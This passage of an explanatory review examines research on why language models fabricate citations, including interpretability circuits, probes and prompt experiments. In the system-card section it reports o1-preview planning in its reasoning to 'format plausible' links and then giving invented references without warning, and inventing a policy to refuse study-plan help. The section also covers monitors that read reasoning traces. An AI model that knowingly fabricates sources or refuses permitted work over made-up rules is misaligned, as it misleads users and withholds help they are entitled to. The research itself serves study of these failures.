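This circuit produces an apology unless something recognises the name, so it does not need to detect that Batkin is unfamiliar. The apparent signal that an answer is missing may only be the absence of a signal that the answer is there. This is a less demanding kind of self-monitoring than the phrase "knows what it doesn't know" suggests.

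To test the circuit, Lindsey and colleagues forced each group of features to a multiple of its reference activation. The figures in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* give the probabilities of the first word that Haiku would then write:

| Question about | Change | Likely first words |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin | None | Start of an apology 99.7% |
| Batkin | "Known answer" × 5 | Chess 51%, tennis 14%, apology 9% |
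| Batkin | "Can't answer" × −10 | Chess 39%, tennis 11.5% |
| Batkin | "Unknown name" × −20 | Chess 88%, apology 1% |
| Jordan | None | Basketball 99.9% |
| Jordan | "Known answer" × −20 | Openings that lead to words such as "Hypothetical" 91% |
| Jordan | "Can't answer" × 20 | Apology 54%, basketball 34% |
| Jordan | "Unknown name" × 20 | Basketball 99% |

Seven of the eight rows fit the circuit. The exception is the last row, where strengthening the "unknown name" features broke Haiku without first making it abstain about Jordan.

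### A paper by Karpathy and a paper by Batson

Lindsey and colleagues used the same circuit to explain a citation error. When a user asked for one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". This is a well-known deep learning paper, but Karpathy did not co-write it. Because the paper exists, this is a citation error, not a fabricated citation. When the user asked the same question about Josh Batson, an Anthropic researcher who co-wrote the study, Haiku said it could not confidently name a paper.

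None of the "known answer" features was active for Batson, and Lindsey and colleagues tested the effect of strengthening them. At five times the reference level, the "unknown name" and "can't answer" groups fell to 10% or less. Haiku now called Batson a researcher who had written several papers, but it still declined to cite a title. At fifteen times, steering produced a fabricated citation. Haiku described Batson as an American author and credited him with "The Batson Principle", a work on ethical decisions in business. The reply at the lower strength suggests that something outside these groups of features also supports abstention.

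For Karpathy, several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. Inhibiting them strengthened the two opposing groups and eventually made Haiku abstain, but it still did not correctly describe what it didn't know. Instead of admitting ignorance, it said that it could not name a paper without knowing which ones the user meant, and added that Karpathy had written many influential papers. Gemma 2 2B had a related problem. When Ferrando and colleagues asked the unsteered model whether it was sure it knew names about which it had got every fact wrong, it leaned towards "yes".

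Once a model has begun to answer, it can complete much of a reference without recalling the work. In another experiment, Haiku was completing a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. It got the year, 1995, by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's founding, using features that it also uses for other addition. When the researchers replaced a feature for adding 6 and 9 with one for adding 9 and 9, the most likely year became 1998. The same addition would give the right year for volume 36 whether or not the article existed, so a year that fits the volume is no evidence that the model remembers the article.

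### Wrong, overridden and unconnected signals

A model that has some signal about missing answers can still fabricate, for reasons that a simplified version of Haiku's circuit helps to separate. Suppose that a model abstains when

d + u − k > p

where *d* is the default tendency to abstain, *u* is the contribution of "unknown name" features, *k* is the contribution of "known answer" features and *p* is the push to give an answer.

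A signal is wrong if *k* is high when the model lacks the answer, because nothing in the circuit then reflects that the answer is missing. It is overridden if the left side of the inequality is correctly high but *p* is higher, perhaps because the user has insisted on ten references. It is unconnected if some other property of the hidden states separates known from unknown but is not in the inequality. A probe could detect an unconnected signal, but changing it would not change the answer.

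Signals can be unconnected because what activates a feature doesn't determine what the feature affects. For example, Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes two features that respond to the colour green. One feeds mainly into features for writing colours as numeric codes, while the other feeds into colour names, including the word "green".

Lindsey and colleagues think the signal was wrong in the Karpathy case. They write that the model "incorrectly guesses", because the name is familiar, that it will be able to name a paper. The activations support this interpretation. If the signal had been correct but overridden, the "can't answer" features should have been strongly active while Haiku answered, but they were at 16% of their reference level or less. Changing the signal also changed the reply, so the two were connected. Steering alone could not have shown whether the signal was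 wrong or overridden, because a large enough increase would push the left side above *p* in either case.

Haiku correctly recognised Karpathy's name but mistakenly treated that recognition as a sign that it could supply a title. Ferrando and colleagues' labels have the same gap, because a model that gets two facts about a film right may not have stored the third. This matters a great deal for references, since a model can often identify who works in a field without having stored what each of them wrote.

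Haiku may also have been able to give a correct answer. One reply in the figures starts with the ImageNet paper, attributes it mainly to Krizhevsky and Hinton, and then names "Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions", which Karpathy co-wrote. If the model could recall that title, the "known answer" features were less mistaken than the explanation implies, and the error was partly that the wrong title came first.

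In the figures, the group of "known answer" features is at 28% for Batkin, who does not exist, but only 16% or less for Karpathy. If both figures use the same scale, these features alone cannot explain why Haiku answered one question and not the other.

### How much of the circuit the researchers found

Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge such gaps. They had to push features far beyond their natural activations to get interesting effects, and the failure with Jordan's name surprised them. They conclude that the features and connections they identified capture only part of the mechanism. Their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose the published examples from these successes.

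The method also treats attention patterns as fixed, so it could not have revealed the effect on attention that Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma and Llama. Both studies found that recognising a name affects abstention, but they examine different parts of the process.

The only evidence specific to citations is one wrong answer about one author, but many requests for references name a topic instead. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that familiar topics also suppress the "can't answer" features. If so, a question about airline liability could make a model stop abstaining even though it can recall few real decisions. That would fit what happened to Schwartz, but the experiments with Karpathy and Batson do not test it.

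### Neurons linked to compliance

Other research bears on *p*, the push to give an answer. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, sampled answers to trivia questions from six open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output, then trained a classifier, restricted to a few neurons, to separate right answers from wrong ones. Chen and colleagues later used a similar measurement for the parts of a reference. The classifier detected many errors using at most 35 of every 100,000 neurons.

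They then tested the classifiers on questions about things that do not exist, such as who manufactures the medicine "volor pri octacap". Accuracy was 96.7% for Llama-3.3-70B, 95.9% for Gemma 3 27B and 71.9% for Gemma 3 4B. For Llama-3.1-8B it was 43.1%, below the 50.6% of a classifier that used random neurons. The neurons therefore generalise to invented names in most of these models, but not all.

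Gao and colleagues also multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. As the factor rose, the models generally became more likely to accept a false premise, such as that cats have feathers. They also followed misleading text, gave up correct answers when a user objected, and carried out harmful requests more often. The increase was uneven for some models and tasks, and it was steeper in the smaller models. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons promote over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy requests at the expense of truth or safety. They also report that the neurons predict hallucinations in the base models, which suggests that the neurons, like the features in Gemma, existed before post-training.

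If they are right, a chatbot could have a correct signal that it lacks a reference and still supply one, because a stronger pressure to comply overrides that signal. Their interventions do not establish this, because strengthening a general tendency to agree would produce the same behaviour in a model that had no such signal.

An independent test of the neurons had mixed results. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search on Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B. They asked every question ten times and kept only those that a model got right all ten times or not at all. Using nine of Gemma's 348,160 neurons, they detected wrong answers to trivia questions with an AUROC of 0.811. The AUROC was 0.974 on biomedical questions with eight neurons, and 0.628 on questions from web searches with four.

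Switching off the nine trivia neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy only slightly, from 49.6% to 47.2%, compared with 48.2% for random neurons from the same layers. The drop is statistically significant, and Cavus and colleagues take it as confirmation of a causal effect. But switching off neurons that cause hallucinations should not make a model less accurate. One possible reason for the drop is that they counted abstentions as wrong answers, so a more cautious model would score lower. Another is that they selected every neuron the classifier used, including any that predicted right answers, whereas Gao and colleagues changed only those that predicted wrong ones.

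The choice of neurons was also partly arbitrary. Across the three sets of questions, 19 of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma were strongly correlated with others that the classifier had not selected. When Cavus and colleagues repeated the selection on resampled data, any two selections shared on average between 45% and 69% of their combined neurons. A classifier limited to a few neurons tends to pick one from each group of similar ones, so the information about errors is probably spread across many more neurons than were selected. The same caution applies to the neurons that Chen and colleagues found for titles and authors, although they kept only neurons that recurred in most of their runs.

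To show that compliance overrides an uncertainty signal, researchers would need to strengthen the compliance neurons while asking a model about made-up names, and record its unknown-entity features at the same time. If the model stopped abstaining while those features stayed as active as before, compliance would have overridden the signal. If the features also weakened, the neurons would have changed the signal itself.

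## Confident errors, and wrong answers from models that hold the right one

Pressure to answer can override a signal of doubt only if there is one, and some wrong answers come with no measurable doubt. Others come from models that give or recognise the right answer when researchers test them another way. Neither case can be explained simply by a model doubting its answer and giving it anyway.

In 2023, Mor Geva and three colleagues published "Dissecting recall of factual associations in auto-regressive language models", a study of how models retrieve facts. Suppose a model is asked who wrote it and names Kevin Meng, who is known for work on editing the facts stored in models. That would be a citation error rather than a fabricated citation, since the paper exists.

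In one version of the example, the model names Meng in all ten sessions, and no test brings out Geva's name. In another, it names Meng but gives the right authors when the user rewords the question. The two errors can also overlap in one model, which names Meng confidently under one wording and Geva reliably under another.

### How often models are confident and wrong

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for confident errors from models that hold the right answer. They began with general-knowledge questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six. They then asked each question again after a short introduction, such as a child's request for help with a school project, and collected the wrong answers.

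They measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, by the gap between that probability and the next most likely token's, and by semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated wrong answers from right ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still counted as certain. The models were versions of Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2, and Gemma's errors were about as confident at 27 billion parameters as at 9 billion.

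One test of the base version of Mistral set the threshold for "certain" at a probability of 0.5, so an answer could count as certain even if the model gave nearly half its probability to other first tokens. The chat version is a clearer case of confident errors, because it gave about 20% of its wrong answers a probability of 0.9 or more.

*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, used more natural prompts. Models gave wrong answers to between 3% and 14% of the questions they could answer, and 9% to 43% of those errors were confident. On questions from Google searches, Mistral got about 9% wrong, and about 40% of its errors were confident by the probability measure. This suggests that it made confident errors on nearly 4% of the questions it could answer, although the two figures come from slightly different sets of prompts. The confident errors also recurred on the same questions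 under different prompts far more often than chance would predict, so they are not just noise.

Both studies start from questions the model can answer, so they leave out cases where the model is confident but doesn't have the right answer. Their percentages therefore exclude the version of the example in which nothing gets the model to produce Geva's name.

In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) gave three models excerpts from company filings and asked for figures that required calculation, such as a growth rate, without filtering the questions by what the models knew. He counted an answer as confident if eight further attempts all agreed with it. On the larger of his two sets of questions, 15% to 23% of confident answers were wrong. His counts imply that the share of errors that were confident varied widely by model, at about 62% for Qwen3-8B, 44% for Gemma 2 9B and 13% for Llama 3.1 8B. Because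 the filings contained the numbers, most of these errors were not failures to recall a fact.

Some errors that look completely confident because the model's attempts agree still leave a trace in its hidden states, but the trace is weak and partly specific to the task. Among the confident answers, Wang's probes detected errors with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.77, compared with 0.55 to 0.63 for the best measure based on output probabilities. In a pilot, a probe on an untrained copy of Qwen3-8B scored about 0.63 using surface features of the text, so the trained models contribute less than the raw scores suggest. The probes' AUROC also fell by 0.07 to 0.16 when Wang applied them to his other set of questions.

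### Errors built on familiar associations

A confident error may leave few internal signs because the model produces it in much the same way as a right answer. A model asked where Barack Obama was born might output "Chicago" because the two names often appear together. The same association would give the right answer if the question were where he lived before becoming president.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, developed a test for such errors. They had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete 12,293 statements about people and things. For each wrong answer, they blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its output probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for right answers, they called the error associated, meaning the model had relied on something it had learned about that name. They called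 the other errors unassociated.

Of Llama's 8,787 errors, 1,406 (16%) were associated errors, compared with 14% of Mistral's. Llama's share varied widely with the subject's fame, from about 1% for the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia readers to about 29% for those with the most.

The researchers then tested how well different detectors could tell each type of error from right answers. These are the AUROCs for Llama:

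| Detector | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token before the answer | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

They also trained Llama to decline questions on which it made unassociated errors, while keeping its right answers. On new questions, it declined 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors, 28% of those that had led to associated errors, and 29.5% of those it had previously answered correctly. It therefore declined questions that had led to associated errors about as often as those it had answered correctly. Training on associated errors instead raised the refusal rate for those questions to only 33%.

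Some of this resemblance comes from the labels. An error got this label only if it depended on the subject's name more than the average right answer did, which favours errors that look like recall. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for their attention measurements, but they found a similar pattern when they corrupted hidden states instead of blocking attention. The cut-off is also strict enough to exclude many right answers, so the 16% depends on where they set it. Still, the results are good evidence that common detectors miss many errors of this type. Hidden states may still contain some information about these errors, since an AUROC of 0.69 is better than guessing.

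If the title of Geva's paper strongly suggests Meng's name to the model, crediting the paper to Meng would be an error of this type. Haiku's answer about Karpathy looks similar, but nobody has run the blocking test on it.

### Separating ignorance from error despite knowledge

The test of six attempts comes from Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*. The model answers each question once by always picking the most probable token and five times by sampling. It "holds the answer" in their sense if all six attempts are right. If none are, they attribute the error to ignorance. They left out the questions with mixed results, which were less than 6% of the total.

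Depending on the prompt, the models got between 4% and 24% of the known answers wrong. The error rate was highest when the prompt began with false answers to other questions, but harmless instructions could also cause errors. Llama 3.1 8B named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal under an ordinary prompt, but named the Arctic fox when told to be truthful and meticulously accurate.

If errors despite knowledge really differ from errors from ignorance, they should be easier to correct without giving the model new information. Adding an instruction to be factual "regardless of any issues in the text" corrected 9% to 51% of errors despite knowledge and at most 3.2% of errors from ignorance. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues steered the models' hidden states towards those typical of right answers, which corrected 13% to 21% of errors despite knowledge and 5% to 7% of errors from ignorance.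 Steering cannot supply a fact the model never learned, so the gap supports the distinction.

A model can have the right answer and still not give it in six attempts. If it names Geva one time in ten, the chance that it never names her in six attempts is about 53% (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). In some cases, a model that seems not to know an answer may therefore just give it rarely.

### Right answers the model never gives

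Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used a definition of knowledge that does not require the model to produce the answer. A model knows a fact to the extent that a score taken from it ranks right answers above wrong ones:

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

If a score puts Geva above three of four wrong candidates, K is 0.75. Knowledge is perfect when K is 1.

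The researchers compared two ways of scoring answers. External scores use the model's output probabilities, including P(True). The internal score comes from a linear classifier trained on about 2,000 other questions to predict from the model's hidden states whether a proposed answer is right. The test had about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and the authorship of works. The authorship questions are the closest this research comes to citations.

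The internal score measured more knowledge than the best external score in all three models tested, by 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Gemma 2 9B and 14% for Llama 3 8B, so how much knowledge a model holds but doesn't express varies widely.

They also sampled 1,000 answers to every question, and for 56% of the questions, all of them were wrong. The researchers then added the right answer to the list by hand. In 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked it above every wrong candidate, although the model had never produced it. An answer that doesn't appear in 1,000 samples probably has a probability below 0.3%, so asking again is very unlikely to produce it.

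This is evidence of recognition, not recall, because the classifier reads hidden states that the model computes after someone has supplied Geva's name.

### Names that appear partway through the model

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, avoided this problem by reading hidden states just before the model began its answer. They tested eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They counted a model as holding the answer if the first token of the right answer could be read from its middle layers more strongly than the first tokens of up to eight other answers to the same type of question.

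Three methods for reading the layers found the right answer in 23% to 43% of failures, depending on the model and method. All three found it in the same 10% to 16% of failures. Chance would put the right token ahead of eight others about 11% of the time, and a control trained on random labels scored 10% to 15%. The raw percentages are clearly above chance, but a good part of them is not evidence of a stored answer.

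Whether the model writes the right token depends on its final scores, called logits, which determine the probabilities:

margin = logit of the right token − logit of its strongest rival

Suppose "Mor" has a logit of 11 and "Kevin" has 13. The margin is −2, which makes "Kevin" e², or about 7.4, times as probable. "Kevin" can be more probable even when Geva's name is readable in the middle layers.

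When Ruscio and Thompson raised the right token's support to the level typical of successful answers, the model chose that token in 83% to 92% of failures, but only 31% to 38% of the full answers were right. In the example, a model forced to start with "Mor" could still continue with "Morgan". The edit's success rate does not measure how often the model held the answer, because the edit requires researchers to know the right answer and worked whether or not that answer had been readable.

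Better evidence comes from questions that a model answered correctly under one prompt format and incorrectly under another. The researchers copied the hidden state from the successful prompt into the failing one, about three-quarters of the way through the layers. The right first token then ranked highest in 56% to 89% of cases, compared with at most 12% when the hidden state came from a different question. There were only 18 to 45 pairs per model, but this shows fairly directly that changing the format can determine whether information about a fact reaches the answer. Ruscio and Thompson warn against treating a readable token as a belief.

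### A verdict lost at the last step

Sometimes the information reaches the output probabilities without changing the answer. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. In this test, the model held the right answer in the sense that a probe trained on other logical structures could tell valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.96.

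The gap between the logits for "yes" and "no" alone distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.89. The model favoured "yes" somewhat even when the conclusion was invalid, but more strongly when it was valid. Requiring a larger gap before counting an answer as "yes" raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without changing the model.

Villuri and colleagues call such a verdict miscalibrated. They call it concealed if a probe can find it but the output probabilities do not reflect it, and undetected if neither the probe nor the probabilities reveal it. The distinction matters because anyone who can see the output probabilities can detect a miscalibrated verdict. When they asked models to check the end points of long paths on a grid, the verdict was undetected.

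These experiments tested logic rather than memory, but a model asked whether a paper exists could fail in the same way, by saying "yes" to every title while giving "yes" a higher probability for real ones. A misplaced dividing line cannot explain the results of Gekhman and colleagues, however, because their measure depends only on how answers rank.

### What follows for the three views

Confident errors support the view that the model errs unknowingly, at least for errors in which no test finds doubt. If the model's probabilities and hidden states are much the same for Meng as they would be for the right author, they contain no warning that the model could have ignored. Kalai and colleagues argue that errors arise when a model cannot distinguish incorrect statements from facts, and associated errors come close to meeting that condition. But associated errors are most common for famous subjects,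 so their cause differs from the one in the theorem about facts seen only once. They also don't support the view for all errors, because about 84% of Llama's errors in the test by Cheang and colleagues were unassociated, and probes detected that type well.

Having the right answer is different from knowing that the answer being given is wrong. A parent who calls one child by another's name knows both names and may not notice the slip. Errors despite knowledge seem to support those who say the model knew, and in *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues call them "dishonest" hallucinations, meaning that the answer does not match the model's internal knowledge. But to show that a model knew "Meng" was false, researchers would need evidence that it registered the conflict with "Geva" as it answered, and none of these experiments provides that.

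Both cases best fit the more cautious view that internal signals can track whether a model is recalling something, or which answer it would recognise, without amounting to an awareness of falsehood. Even so, a signal of recall does not show that an answer is correct, because the recalled association may be wrong.

None of these studies estimates what share of fabricated citations or citation errors is confident, or comes from a model that holds the right answer. The 9% from Gekhman and colleagues covers questions about spouses, manufacturers and record labels as well as authors. Holding the right answer also means something different when the work is invented. A model can store the author names for Geva's paper and fail to produce them, but *Varghese* is an invented case, so there are no real judges or page number to recall. The right answer would have been that no such case exists, or the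 name of a real case that supports the same point.

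## Fabrication when the model states its doubt or could abstain

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and in a few recorded cases this reasoning includes a remark that the model can't look up the references it is about to give. This is the most direct evidence that a model can fabricate knowingly, because the remark is in plain language and comes before the references, not in reply to a later question.

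### How OpenAI screened o1's reasoning

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working before its answer. Researchers call this working a chain of thought or reasoning trace, and the answer continues from it.

The *o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024), a report dated 5 December on safety tests of the o1 reasoning models, describes a search for deception in such traces. It defines deception as knowingly giving a user incorrect information, or omitting crucial information in a way that could leave the user with a false belief. OpenAI ran about 100,000 synthetic prompts. GPT-4o read each trace and answer and gave a reason whenever it flagged one as deceptive. OpenAI then sorted those reasons into categories.

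GPT-4o flagged 180 of 102,443 responses. OpenAI classed 43 of them, about 0.04% of all responses, as "intentional hallucinations", in which the model made up information and its trace contained evidence that it was aware of doing so. These occurred mainly when a prompt asked for articles, websites, books or similar sources that the model could not easily check without internet search.

The 0.04% is a share of all prompts, not just those that asked for references, and OpenAI does not say how many did. If 1% of prompts asked for references and all 43 cases came from them, the rate among those prompts would be about 4%. The figure also leaves out any invented reference whose trace shows no sign of awareness, so it is weak evidence of how often the model fabricated.

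OpenAI (2024) had reported many more cases in the first version of the card, dated 12 September, which covered the early release o1-preview.

| | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| Responses screened | 102,443 | 102,443 |
| Flagged as deceptive | 811 | 180 |
| Intentional hallucinations | 389 | 43 |
| Unintentional hallucinations | 183 | No such category |
| Invented policies | No such category | 91 |
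| Overconfident answers | 18 | No such category |
| Other | 221 | 46 |

The ninefold drop in intentional hallucinations is hard to interpret because the categories changed between versions, and the December card attributes the flagged responses to o1 in one sentence and to o1-preview in another. The blogger thezvi argues in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that much of the December testing did not use the released model.

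In September, OpenAI classed about two-thirds of the flagged hallucinations as intentional. That share does not apply to all of o1-preview's errors, because GPT-4o was screening for deception and was unlikely to flag ordinary errors. Such errors were common, and o1-preview had a hallucination rate of 44% on SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions.

The label "intentional" also depends on GPT-4o's judgement. GPT-4o was 92% accurate on a small set of examples OpenAI had collected. Its false alarm rate on ordinary responses must have been far below 8%, because a rate of 8% would have produced about 8,000 flags instead of 180. But real cases are rare, so even one false alarm per thousand responses would account for about 100 of the 180 flags. OpenAI does not report how many flags a person confirmed.

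### Later system cards

*Reading the Mind of the Machine* (2025), an article from the American think tank AEI, describes how OpenAI later extended this monitoring to live conversations, where it checked GPT-5's reasoning for deception. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it put the rate of deceptive responses at 2.1%, compared with 4.8% for its earlier model o3. These rates cover many kinds of deception, so they are not comparable with the 0.04% for o1.

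For newer models, OpenAI estimates the rates before release. It takes real conversations, removes identifying details, has the new model write a new final reply, and labels that reply automatically. The categories in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) include "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", a behaviour the company had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports an apparent rise in "fabricated facts" compared with GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI suspects that part of the rise comes from removing identifying details, which may cause false alarms and affect the two models differently. In a separate test on conversations in which users had reported errors, GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often because it made more claims in each. The evidence therefore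 doesn't show whether knowing fabrication has become more or less common since o1.

### Two traces about references

In an exchange in the September card, a user who had been discussing brownie recipes with o1-preview asked for more references. The trace contained a plan to "provide actual or plausible links", followed by a reminder that "the model cannot retrieve actual URLs, so should format plausible ones". The answer listed twelve references that, according to OpenAI, do not exist, and it did not warn the user.

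This trace is good evidence that the model registered that it could not look up links. It is weaker evidence that the model took any particular link to be false, because a model that cannot search may still remember an address, and "actual or plausible" includes real links. It is weaker still as evidence that the model knew its developer would object, because in the trace the model treats plausible links as the proper response when real ones are unavailable.

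In the forum discussion *Why is o1 so deceptive*, the opening post argues that the user was plainly asking for real references and that the model knew this, in the sense that it would have said so if asked. A reply points out that the first reference names a real website, Sally's Baking Addiction, which has many brownie recipes. It adds that GPT-4o treated the invented address as real when questioned about it.

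The first argument is persuasive about what the user wanted, but a model that would answer a question correctly if asked may not have considered it while writing. GPT-4o's reply shows that one model could mistake the address for a real one. However, o1-preview is a different model, and GPT-4o's reply doesn't account for the reminder in the trace.

The main example in the December card is less clear. After a long conversation about detectors, a user asked for papers, and the model cited a 2018 article by Souza and Santos in the *Journal of Synchrotron Radiation*. OpenAI could not find the article in a quick search, and writes that the trace suggests the model knew it could not make up or find references. But the published excerpt contains only a plan to give references on the topics already discussed, followed by the references. OpenAI replaced parts of the trace with short summaries, so the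 admission may have been in those parts.

### Whether a trace reflects the computation

A model can make things up in its trace as well as in its answer. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two open-weight models, warns that their traces can contain hallucinated content. The o1 results include 91 examples, out of 180 flagged responses, in which the model invented a policy and withheld information because of it. In one of them, a user wanted help with a study plan for a Chinese university, and the model compared such help to "doping" in its trace and refused.

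That trace was wrong about the rules but matched what the model did next, so a false statement in a trace can still help predict the answer. The reminder about links could be misleading in a different way, because the model may have learned to write it whenever a user wants web addresses, whether or not it remembers them. To test this, researchers could compare how often such reminders appear before real links and before invented ones. If the rates were the same, the reminder would not be evidence of doubt about any particular link.

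Preference optimisation trains a model towards responses that a scoring model rates highly. *Truthful or Fabricated?* shows that this training can also make the explanation in a model's trace less faithful to the process behind the answer. The scoring model rewards both a good response and an acceptable explanation, and these goals can conflict.

Traces are still worth taking seriously. Unlike an explanation written afterwards, a remark in the trace about missing links can influence the answer, because the answer continues from the trace. Traces also help to identify what a model is doing. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.4 Thinking, monitors that could read the trace identified safety-relevant behaviour substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs.

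The model also seems to have little ability to disguise its reasoning. When the researchers told GPT-5.4 Thinking to control its trace, for instance by avoiding certain words or using only lower-case letters, it succeeded in 0.3% of 10,000-character traces. This makes deliberate concealment less likely, but remarks in the trace may still be inaccurate. In some of the monitoring tests, the traces mentioned a hint and appeared to use it, but the hint had no clear effect on the final answers. OpenAI could not rule out that the model sometimes overstated its use of the hint.

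### The same model under different instructions

Traces are useful only for models that write them. Naboulsi instead kept a model's weights fixed and changed what the prompt asked for. The experiment used 900 questions, divided equally among US federal case law, medicine and other research. Within each subject, a third of the questions were about well-known works, a third were about real but little-cited works, and a third had no correct citation because the work did not exist.

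Naboulsi searched four databases for similar titles and rejected any candidate with even a partial match, to make sure the works in the last group were invented. A second check removed candidates whose meaning was too close to that of a real work.

Each model answered every question under four conditions:

1. the question alone;
2. the question plus a request for at least two academic citations;
3. the question plus an instruction to admit uncertainty instead of guessing at a source;
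4. the question plus a request for at least three detailed paragraphs, with no mention of sources.

The twelve models came from three families: Tülu 3 with 8 billion parameters, Tülu 3 with 70 billion, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. Each family had four checkpoints, which are saved copies from successive stages of training. The first was the base model, the second had been trained to imitate example answers, the third had been through preference optimisation, and the fourth was the released version. Together the models produced 43,200 responses.

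Among the post-trained checkpoints, an estimated 34.2% of responses contained at least one fabricated citation when the prompt was the question alone, 45.5% when it also asked for a longer answer but not citations, and 73.7% when it asked for citations. Length therefore accounts for some of the increase, but the request for citations added about 28 percentage points more.

The direction of this effect is much more certain than the exact rates, and its size depends on how Naboulsi labelled the citations. A hand check of 20 citations that the databases had confirmed found that 8 were fabricated, so a language model with web search re-examined the ones that could change a result. Without this correction, the gap between the two requests was about 13 points. The hand check also covered 60 citations that the language model had called fabricated, and the model was right about 48 of them.

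The outcome measure also makes the effect look larger, because it counts any response with at least one fabricated citation. If 40% of a model's citations are fabricated, independently of one another, a response with one citation has a 40% chance of containing a fabrication, and a response with two has a 64% chance. Naboulsi found that much of the effect came from models citing more, although some of it remained after adjusting for the number of citations.

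By contrast, the base models' rate fell from 9.0% to 0.8% when the prompt asked for citations. They rarely cited anything (only 5% of the OLMo base model's responses contained a citation), so the drop was not a sign of caution.

Naboulsi later added three more checkpoints, including a base version of Qwen2.5-72B. With these included, the rise among post-trained models was almost the same as before (35.2% to 74.9%). The new base model behaved differently from the others. Its rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when the prompt asked for citations, so a base model is not always less prone to this kind of fabrication.

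Newer commercial systems may respond similarly to older open-weight models. Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, checked a small sample of 36 academic-style documents from Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Stricter citation requirements were associated with more invalid or inconsistent references, while prompts without such requirements more often led to unsupported claims.

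### A prediction that failed

Naboulsi asked whether fabrication is a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure is meant to track. A grader who counts references without checking them would reward invented ones. If post-training had taught models to exploit this, Naboulsi expected fabrication to rise most steeply on questions about obscure works. A real citation exists for these questions, so an answer with a citation looks credible, but the model is unlikely to have memorised the real one.

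Fabrication on questions about obscure works rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% in the released ones, but it rose about as much on questions about well-known works. With each stage of training, the odds of fabrication grew 1.09 times as fast for obscure works as for well-known ones (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.21, which includes no difference).

This first result was inconclusive, because the experiment had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. With fifteen checkpoints, the chance rose to 83%, and the estimate fell to 0.93, slightly opposite to the predicted direction. Most of the overall rise had occurred by the second checkpoint, when the models had learned only to imitate example answers, so it is hard to attribute the rise to preference optimisation in particular.

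The results also fit a simpler explanation that requires no reward for fabrication. Post-training teaches models to follow instructions, and a model that follows an instruction to give two citations will supply two even if it can recall only one. Naboulsi accepts that the experiment cannot distinguish this explanation from reward hacking, and that doing so would require changing the reward during training.

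The results for each type of question support the simpler explanation. These are the shares of responses with a fabricated citation, averaged over the twelve original checkpoints, including the base models:

| Question about | Question alone | Citations requested | Uncertainty permitted | Long answer requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A well-known work | 16% | 45% | 11% | 14% |
| An obscure work | 29% | 51% | 8% | 30% |
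| A nonexistent work | 55% | 61% | 14% | 68% |

Asking for citations made the biggest difference on questions about well-known works, where the fabrication rate nearly tripled. A model may well recall the famous work but not a second source to cite with it. For nonexistent works, asking for a long answer led to more fabrication than asking for citations, so a prompt can cause fabrication without mentioning sources.

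Naboulsi also showed that a grader that relies on surface features could encourage fabrication. A simple classifier that saw only surface features, such as the number and format of citations, preferred the released OLMo model's response to the base model's in 86% of pairs, but in only 52% of pairs where both responses had the same number of citations. A grader of this kind would reward responses for having more citations, but the experiment doesn't show that any developer used one.

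### When the prompt permits uncertainty

Allowing the same model to admit uncertainty reduced its fabrication rate on questions about nonexistent works from 55% to 14%. The share of responses that cited anything also fell, from 68% to 32%.

The instruction reduced fabrication by 29% for well-known works, 72% for obscure works and 75% for nonexistent ones. If it had only made models cite less often, fabrication should have fallen by about the same proportion for every type of question. The models seem to have withheld citations more often on questions they could not answer, which requires some information about which questions those are.

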